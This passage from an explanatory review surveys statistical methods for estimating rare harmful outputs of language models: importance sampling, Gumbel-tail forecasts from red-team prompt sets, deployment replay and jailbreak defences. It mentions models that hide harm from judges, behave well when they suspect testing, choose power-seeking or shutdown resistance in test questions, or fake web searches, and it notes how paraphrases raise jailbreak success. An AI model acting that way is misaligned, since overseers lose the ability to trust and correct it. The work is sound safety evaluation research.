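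For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and let q(x) be the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

P = Σ p(x) h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

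But the sum is now an average over answers from the proposal, in which a harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x), its weight, and a harmless one counts as zero. So the evaluator draws k answers from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

On average this equals P, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. The weights are easy to calculate for a language model because it assigns a probability to each next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

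Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, two of them harmful, and the original model gives a harmful one with probability 1 in 10,000.

| Answer | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Harmful answer A | 0.009% | 40% | 0.000225 | 0.001% | 9 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0001 | 49.999% | 0.00002 |

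If 100 draws from the good proposal give 50 refusals, 41 copies of answer A, and 9 copies of answer B, the estimate is (41 × 0.000225 + 9 × 0.0001)/100, or 0.0101%. The true value is 0.01%. The typical error with 100 draws is about 11% of the true value, and direct sampling would need about 890,000 answers to match that accuracy.

The poor proposal also gives harmful answers half of the time, but they are almost all answer B, while answer A accounts for 90% of the original model's risk. In about 999 out of 1,000 runs of 100 draws, A never appears and the estimate is around 0.001%, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining run, A appears once, with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to about 9%, 900 times too high. The average over all runs is still correct, but an evaluator who does one run will almost certainly get a large underestimate. The evaluator would see no sign of the problem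 in the sample, because it contains about 50 harmful answers with identical weights.

This problem is worse for real answers because they are long. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A strongly altered model gives more harmful answers, but it also differs more from the original, so the model that gives the most harmful answers is not the best one to sample from.

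The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model, which in the example means A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Both weights would then be 0.0001, so a single draw would give the exact probability of a harmful answer. Researchers usually can't sample from this ideal, so Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to search automatically for the closest available setting, then used one proposal for all the requests. For every model they tested, the chosen setting had a smaller error than the alternatives.

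With 1,000 samples per request, the method mostly agreed with direct sampling of 10,000 answers. Across the tests it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The gain was far smaller than in the three-answer example because real harmful answers take many forms. The researchers also tested two models on leading but harmless questions, measuring how often the models flattered the user or invented facts. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two. Needing fewer samples made it practical to test paraphrases of each request and to forecast the risk from unseen prompts.

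The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If direct sampling finds one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so agreement with the sampled figure is a weak test of the method. The main comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4, the method gives a probability of five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

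Agreement with direct sampling is not evidence that the judge is accurate, because both methods use the same judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true elicitation probability is one in 10,000, both methods will estimate about 11 in 10,000. If a capable system concealed the harm in its answers, both estimates would be too low.

Altering the model requires access to its weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but have not tested them. I expect conversations to be hard, because the importance weights multiply from one turn to the next.

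### Failures too rare to find

Importance sampling still requires the failure to occur in some samples, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the worst failures may be too rare for that. Developers commonly deal with rare failures through adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause the failure and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer cause it. This can miss a catastrophe because users may try inputs the red team never considered, attackers may search with more resources, and a capable model with harmful aims may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

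Such a model would presumably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its probability of acting catastrophically would be higher than a harmless model's, even if both were far too small to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center hoped to detect this difference from the structure of the network. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability can be calculated as 10⁻⁴⁰ without finding an example. But if they always occur together, it is 1%, so the difficulty is in knowing how the features depend on one another. The proposal also assumes an automatic detector of catastrophic actions, which the researchers did not know how to build. They acknowledged that their methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

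*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the fullest comparison from this programme. It studied the prompt tail. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the prompts, which were random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code or English words. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, using only 65,536 runs. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities by running each of three very small models on about 4.3 billion prompts. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, so direct sampling with 65,536 runs would usually find nothing.

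Two of the four methods used importance sampling, drawing more often from prompts likely to produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other fitted a bell curve and barely improved on guessing a constant. Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition.

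Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in extrapolation. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, no search could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. They also pointed out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since both depend on finding bad inputs. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search can find. Their own task was artificial, because a developer worried about a single token could block it.

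The ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton used a score that is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. A new method, which searches the space of activations in stages, was more accurate when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, but quadratic logit decomposition did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

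The original score penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A safety evaluator may well want that asymmetry, but it favors methods that err toward overestimating.

Later work has made progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than direct sampling. The method applies to wide, untrained networks with random weights, which are still very different from a deployed language model.

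### Reaching the tail in stages

Another approach moves towards the tail gradually, keeping track of the probability as it goes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The paper estimated how often the model would continue one fixed opening with text that is very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

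Their method starts with a finished story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps the new ending if it scores higher, and sometimes if it scores lower. After many repetitions, this Markov chain samples stories from a version of the model's distribution tilted towards difficult text. The researchers increased the tilt in ten steps, then combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the original probabilities, much as in importance sampling. They compared this with direct sampling of 4.2 million stories, which used about the same number of tokens.

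Direct sampling found almost nothing beyond the range of difficulty in the training stories. The Markov chain method reached well beyond that range and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, with much narrower error ranges in the tail. Because reading difficulty is graded, adding up the probabilities from the highest difficulty down gives a true exceedance curve, although for difficulty instead of harm. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

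Many of the highest-scoring stories were not difficult prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula treats as a very long word. A search for high scores on an automated harm judge could similarly fill the tail with answers that the judge overrates. The approach also needs a score that rises gradually, because if nearly every answer scores zero for harm, there are too few differences in score to guide the chain toward harmful answers.

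*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered distribution. The method pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished answers that look likely to turn out badly, and drops some of the rest. Each answer has a weight, and the copies share the weight of the answers they replace. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted unfinished answers look dangerous, so together they hold 2% of the weight. Replacing them with 50 copies gives each copy a weight of 0.04%. If 5 of the 50 end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2%. At that rate, 100 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answer.

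Bad guesses about which answers look dangerous make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The same samples also remain valid if the evaluator changes the definition of harm, which helps when drawing an exceedance curve, because the curve requires an estimate at each of several levels of severity. But a proposal built for one definition may rarely produce the answers that matter under another, like the poor proposal in the example above. The method also needs access to the model's internal activations, because the guesses are based on them.

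*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses, and tests it on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure measured in these models was an excessively long response, which wastes money and computing time. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest responses, and makes small changes to these until it has 1,000 prompts whose responses are all at least as long as the shortest of those 100. It then repeats the process, and each round reaches responses ten times rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 3,700 queries gave the following curve.

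| Length of response | Share of prompts that reach it |
|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.03% |

This is an exceedance curve for response length, which is a real cost. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one response that reached 20,000 tokens. With GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, 1.3% of responses reached that length.

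The percentages describe artificial prompts, though, each a string of 40 tokens selected at random with the help of a small language model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. In tests on open models, changing the small model that supplied the prompts sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates in ordinary use. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in four test cases, but the researchers did not check the method at much smaller probabilities.

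### Estimating the average of the worst runs

None of these methods estimates ES. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for processes with several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer. Each run gets a score, and ES here is the average score of the worst runs, so a lower ES is worse. If 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1, the worst 10% consists of all the zeros and three-quarters of the 0.5s, so ES is 0.3.

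Estimating tail risk from complete runs is slow because few of them reach the steps where the worst outcomes arise. An evaluator can often start a run partway through, for example by writing the prompt for a particular review step. Tail-Influence Sampling sets the number of queries for each step.

A step's influence, σ, is the typical effect of one random outcome at that step on the ES estimate. It is large when the outcomes vary and the variation changes the worst runs. A step that gets n queries adds about σ²/n to the squared error of the estimate, so for a fixed budget the total is smallest when each step's n is proportional to its σ. Suppose two steps have influences of 9 and 1 and the budget is 100 queries. An equal split gives a squared error of 81/50 + 1/50 = 1.64, while a split of 90 and 10 gives 81/90 + 1/10 = 1.

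Since the influences are unknown, the method uses part of the budget for a pilot that samples every step equally. If the pilot misses a rare bad outcome, that step looks harmless and gets too few queries later. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also tested an "anchored" version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs visit each step. The table gives each version's squared error divided by that of an equal split, so values below 1 are improvements.

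| Test | Plain version | Anchored version |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, only one of which affects the tail | 0.16–0.22 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Ten steps with equal influence | 4.3–5.4 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Inventory management, median of 18 cases | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-4B and GLM4-32B | 1.38 and 1.77 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Financial questions, Qwen3-4B | no clear difference | 0.09–0.10 |

When every step matters equally, an equal split is already best and the pilot doesn't help. The models answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then reconsidered each one up to five times. For two of the six models, poor pilots made the plain version do worse than an equal split, and the anchored version fixed this.

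Comparisons with complete runs are more informative because an equal split is a weak baseline. In CliffWalking, a standard simulation of an agent on a slippery path beside a cliff, the plain version had 76% less squared error than complete runs with the same budget and 41% less than a split based on visits. On the financial questions, the anchored version did better than complete runs with the model Phi-4-mini at larger budgets, but worse with Qwen3-4B. All the language-model tests used stored responses, and the scores measured accuracy rather than harm.

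On the financial questions, allocating queries by their effect on the average score, with the same anchoring, also gave clearly lower error in 15 of 16 settings. Bourigault and colleagues explain that this is because, if only 2% of runs fall short of a perfect score, the worst 10% contains all of those runs and is otherwise perfect. ES then equals (average − 0.9 × perfect score)/0.1, so it contains no information beyond the average. For a failure as rare as one in 10,000, ES could differ from a rescaled average only if it covered the worst 0.01% of runs or fewer.

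## Experiments that forecast the worst prompts from a small red-team set

An evaluator can use importance sampling to measure how often a known prompt causes a failure. But users will send many prompts that nobody tested, and the worst of these will probably be more dangerous than anything in the test set. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the Gumbel-tail method to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts will be. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small red-team set, see how quickly the highest values rise as the set grows, and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

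The forecast can give a warning before any failure has occurred. If 1,000 prompts all produce refusals, the failure count is zero and there is no trend to extend. But their elicitation probabilities may still range from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, and the top of that range shows how close the model came to failing.

### Fitting the line

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.

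Let S(ψ) be the share of all prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The evaluator estimates a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set. Now let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

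Jones and colleagues print this last formula with log n − b instead of log n + b. This must be a sign error, because substituting their version into the equation for the line does not give 1/n. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4 as n grows from 100 to 1,000, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

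| Number of prompts, n | −log₁₀ p | Probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 98.6% for the first row instead of one in a million. Extending log p itself in a straight line would also fail, because p would reach 100% at 100,000 prompts and exceed it soon after.

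The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest measured values. If the measured value at 1,000 prompts were about 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The line need not be straight. Extreme value theory allows three kinds of limit for the largest value in a sample, and a straight line corresponds to only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. (In the generalised Pareto family, this means the scores have a shape parameter of zero.) Jones and colleagues argue for a straight line by analogy. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, and trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. This makes the assumption plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

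### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, and p(n) is its forecast. In the example it is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the n at which p(n) reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%.

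Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

It is unrelated to the catastrophe modellers' aggregate curve, which adds up losses. Many small probabilities can combine into a large one. For a million prompts in the example, the forecast for the worst prompt is only 6.5%, but the average chance of at least one failure is about 73%.

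### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers split these into many separate test sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the true values for the deployment set, and did this for four models.

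In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence, which made it practical to check so many prompts. But this probability understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in other words.

The comparison method, a log-normal fit, draws a bell curve through all the scores in the test set, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

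| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, one key word of the sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved.

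The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

The gap between the methods is widest for behaviour frequency, where a moderate error in the extreme scores becomes a very large error in how often prompts cross a threshold. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many test sets reduced the error from 0.8 to about 0.4. Much of the error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test set.

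The most realistic test checked answers for a key term instead of using a fixed sentence. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. One hundred answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, so they drew 500 where too few prompts had produced any harmful answer. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would match the worst one tested. Where the highest probability was below 50% in testing but above it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were already fairly high, which leaves less room for large errors.

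The misaligned choices in the table come from an experiment without an attacker. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each one, the model being tested answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The errors for worst-query risk are very small partly because of easy cases, in which some system prompt in the test set had already made the model choose the bad option. In the other cases, the errors were 0.19 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined answers across random groups of ten questions, neither method was clearly better. Answers to two-option questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

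Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to plan red-teaming. With a fixed budget, a red team could write many prompts with a cheap model or 10 to 100 times fewer with a better one, and the researchers used the forecast to predict which option would find the more dangerous prompt. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The gain was small, but many of these choices hardly mattered. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

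### What a small test set can miss

All of these experiments drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same pool, so the two sets differed only in size. That difference alone can make the forecast fail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a far more dangerous kind than the rest. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly contain several. The ten highest test scores then come only from milder kinds of prompt, and the forecast line falls far below the real worst case.

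Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, separate this error from two others. Chance in the ranking usually pushes the forecast up. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but on a logarithmic scale the share that exceeds it is smaller on average, so the scores seem to climb faster than they do. This fits the original forecasts, which tended to be too high. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way, depending on whether the true scores bend above or below the line.

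They then tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the worst forecast for each model, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size.

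This test is harsher than the original. The test sets had only 44 prompts, and each figure is for the least favourable deployment size. An offensive first word is also a weak sign of harm. The direction of the error could change with larger test sets. For the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test set were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

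Overestimates are likely when a score has a ceiling, because the line keeps rising after the real scores level off. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a related problem with an automated toxicity rater whose maximum score is 1. Very different toxic texts all score above 0.995, so a curve fitted to the highest scores describes the rater's ceiling and reveals little about the model. The elicitation score avoids a ceiling only if the evaluator can precisely measure probabilities close to 1.

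Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it further (fine-tune it) so that its worst scores fall nearer the line. In a game where the prompts were attempts to make a small model reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. An earlier attempt on those prompts shows the risk of training against a measurement. The forecasts improved greatly, but the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked had stopped giving usable replies, and most of the output was asterisks.

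### Rewording the same request

Real users rarely word a request exactly as it appears in a benchmark. To test how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 prompts in total. The paraphrases kept the meaning and used no tricks to get around the safeguards. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability.

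Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request mentioned earlier, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For a request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 10 million to 28%. These raised figures are the highest of 25 estimates, and picking the highest favours those that are too high by chance. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect is large. The table gives the share of requests, in a subset of 100, that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

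| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A benchmark with one wording of each request therefore says little about any particular request. Estimates for many wordings together can still be informative. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the prompts in an evaluation set and used it to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

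1 − Fⁿ.

For example, if one evaluation prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, there is a 39% chance that 500 new prompts will include at least one such prompt. The forecasts closely matched the results at several thresholds.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The researchers split the data by prompt, not by request, so the evaluation set contained an average of seven or eight paraphrases of each request, and nearly all the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already measured. Keeping all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have shown whether the forecast works for new requests. The formula also does not extrapolate. If no evaluation prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. An evaluator would then need something like the Gumbel-tail line, and importance sampling could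 provide better elicitation probabilities for that method than the probability of one fixed sentence.

### Red-team prompts and real use

A forecast for 100,000 red-team prompts does not apply to 100,000 user queries, which may include few such prompts. Suppose that one real query in 10,000 resembles the red-team set in the worked example. A million queries then contain only 100 such prompts, and the forecast for the worst of them is one in a million, compared with 6.5% for the worst of 100,000. If the service later attracts more attackers and the share rises to one in 100, the same traffic contains 10,000 such prompts, and the forecast rises about 2,000-fold to 0.2%, even though the model has not changed. Eshra and colleagues make a similar point about automated red-teaming, which finds severe failures by concentrating on prompts that cause them and so does not measure how probable those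 failures are.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious difficulty because the method treats each prompt as a random draw from a fixed pool, and a person who reads a refusal and rewrites the request is not drawing at random. Such a person might need only 50 attempts to reach a prompt that the automated red team would write once in a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues say they did not study adaptive attackers or changes in how people use a model. Angell and colleagues' random split excludes both by design.

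Forecasts of the worst prompts can fail even when the test prompts look like real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of prompts can be nearly identical by standard measures of overall similarity while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. Their construction adds two much more dangerous prompts to every n ordinary ones, which barely changes the overall collection but determines the worst case in a deployment of n. In the password game, taking the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types raised the squared forecast error about 4.5-fold.

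A developer can allow for some differences between testing and deployment. If prompts that score above any high threshold are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, forecasting for 10n prompts instead of n accounts for this. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to 1.7%. The developer still has to justify the factor of ten, and no factor can account for a kind of attack that is missing from the test set.

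### Replaying past traffic

Developers with a product already in use can test a new model on past conversations instead of guessing what people will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

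The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The study also compared the replay with a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, which resembles a red-team set. On the kinds of misbehaviour where this comparison was possible, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

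The forecasts of the rates themselves were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Its largest error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

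Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered fairly little between these releases. Even forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. OpenAI had expected the older data to do worse, because people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and because the uses of AI have changed.

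This is encouraging for failures common enough to measure, but it does not apply to the worst prompts. A few unusual conversations in a million can determine the worst case while hardly affecting an average rate.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than standard evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similar share of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a red-team forecast would be too low, whatever the shape of the tail.

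Like any other direct count, the replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. In its summary of the method, OpenAI still recommends traditional evaluations for rare but severe risks. Developers could instead use replayed conversations as the test set for a Gumbel-tail forecast. This would settle how common dangerous prompts are in ordinary use, but the underestimates on WildChat suggest that developers would have to check such forecasts against later traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that draws risky conversations more often. They acknowledge that this would not reveal failures that depend on a new ability, such as access to a tool that the previous model did not have, because the old conversations may contain nothing that would prompt the model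 to use it.

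## Experiments on defences: do they remove severe failures or only mild ones?

Suppose the service in the worked example adds a filter that blocks 99% of its mild failures, which cost $1,000 each, and no other failures. The table compares this filter with one that blocks only 99% of the severe failures.

| Measure | No filter | Blocks 99% of mild failures | Blocks 99% of severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
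| Failures a year | 101.01 | 2.01 | 101.00 |
| Expected yearly loss | $700,000 | $601,000 | $205,000 |
| Average loss per failure | $6,900 | $299,000 | $2,000 |
| 99% VaR | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |
| 99% ES | $50.2 million | $50.1 million | $1.0 million |

The first filter cuts the number of failures by 98%, but the expected loss by only 14% and the 99% ES by 0.2%. The second filter cuts the expected loss by 71% and the 99% ES by 98%, but it hardly changes the number of failures, so an evaluation that only counts failures would show no benefit.

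The average loss per failure is also misleading. The first filter raises it 43-fold by removing the mild failures that kept the average down, even though no failure has become worse. The VaR ranks the two filters correctly but greatly understates the difference between them.

### Curves that meet and curves that cross

Plotting how many failures a year exceed each cost shows what each filter does. The first filter cuts the total number of failures from 101.01 a year to 2.01, but those costing more than $1,000 stay at 1.01, so the curves before and after the change start far apart and are identical from $1,000 up. With the second filter, the two curves almost coincide at low costs and separate above $100,000, where the rate drops from one failure in 100 years to one in 10,000.

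The vertical axis has to show the number of failures per year or per query. If an analyst plots the share of failures above each cost instead, the first filter looks harmful, because the share costing more than $1,000 rises from 1% to 50%.

The curves can also cross. Suppose the first filter works so well that staff stop checking the service's work, and severe failures become twice as common. The number of failures still falls by 98%, but the expected loss rises from $700,000 to $1.1 million. The expected loss, VaR and ES cannot rise if the new curve is at or below the old one at every cost, but when the curves cross, one of these measures can rise while another falls.

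### Four defences against jailbreaks

Few studies of defences publish enough of the severity distribution to check whether they remove severe failures or only mild ones. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) does. It presents a defence that inserts punctuation marks into a prompt at points chosen by an automated search. Many jailbreaks stop working when their exact wording is changed, while an ordinary question keeps its meaning.

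The researchers sent 1,120 harmful requests to 33 open models, both in their original form and with each of 22 kinds of jailbreak. A language model scored each response from 0 for no answer to 10 for a complete and direct one. This gave 849,321 scored responses without the defence and as many with it. They also tested three existing defences. RA-LLM drops random parts of the prompt, Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, and Llama Guard is a separate model that screens prompts and responses.

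The first two rows of the table are points on an exceedance curve for the score.

| | No defence | AlcaTRAz | RA-LLM | Goal Prioritization | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 3 or higher | 93.9% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Scores of 8 or higher | 49.8% | 26.9% | 52.7% | 54.8% | 6.0% |
| Average score | 6.65 | 4.48 | 5.52 | 5.98 | 1.30 |
| Average score on harmless questions | 8.62 | 8.35 | 8.28 | 5.70 | 1.10 |

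AlcaTRAz reduced severe failures by about as much as milder ones. The share of responses scoring 8 to 10 fell by 46%, and the share scoring 3 to 7 fell by 48%, from 44.1% to 23.0%. The share of near-refusals, which score 0 to 2, rose from 6.1% to 50.1%. The whole curve fell by about the same proportion, with little effect on answers to harmless questions. But more than a quarter of the harmful prompts still got a nearly complete answer.

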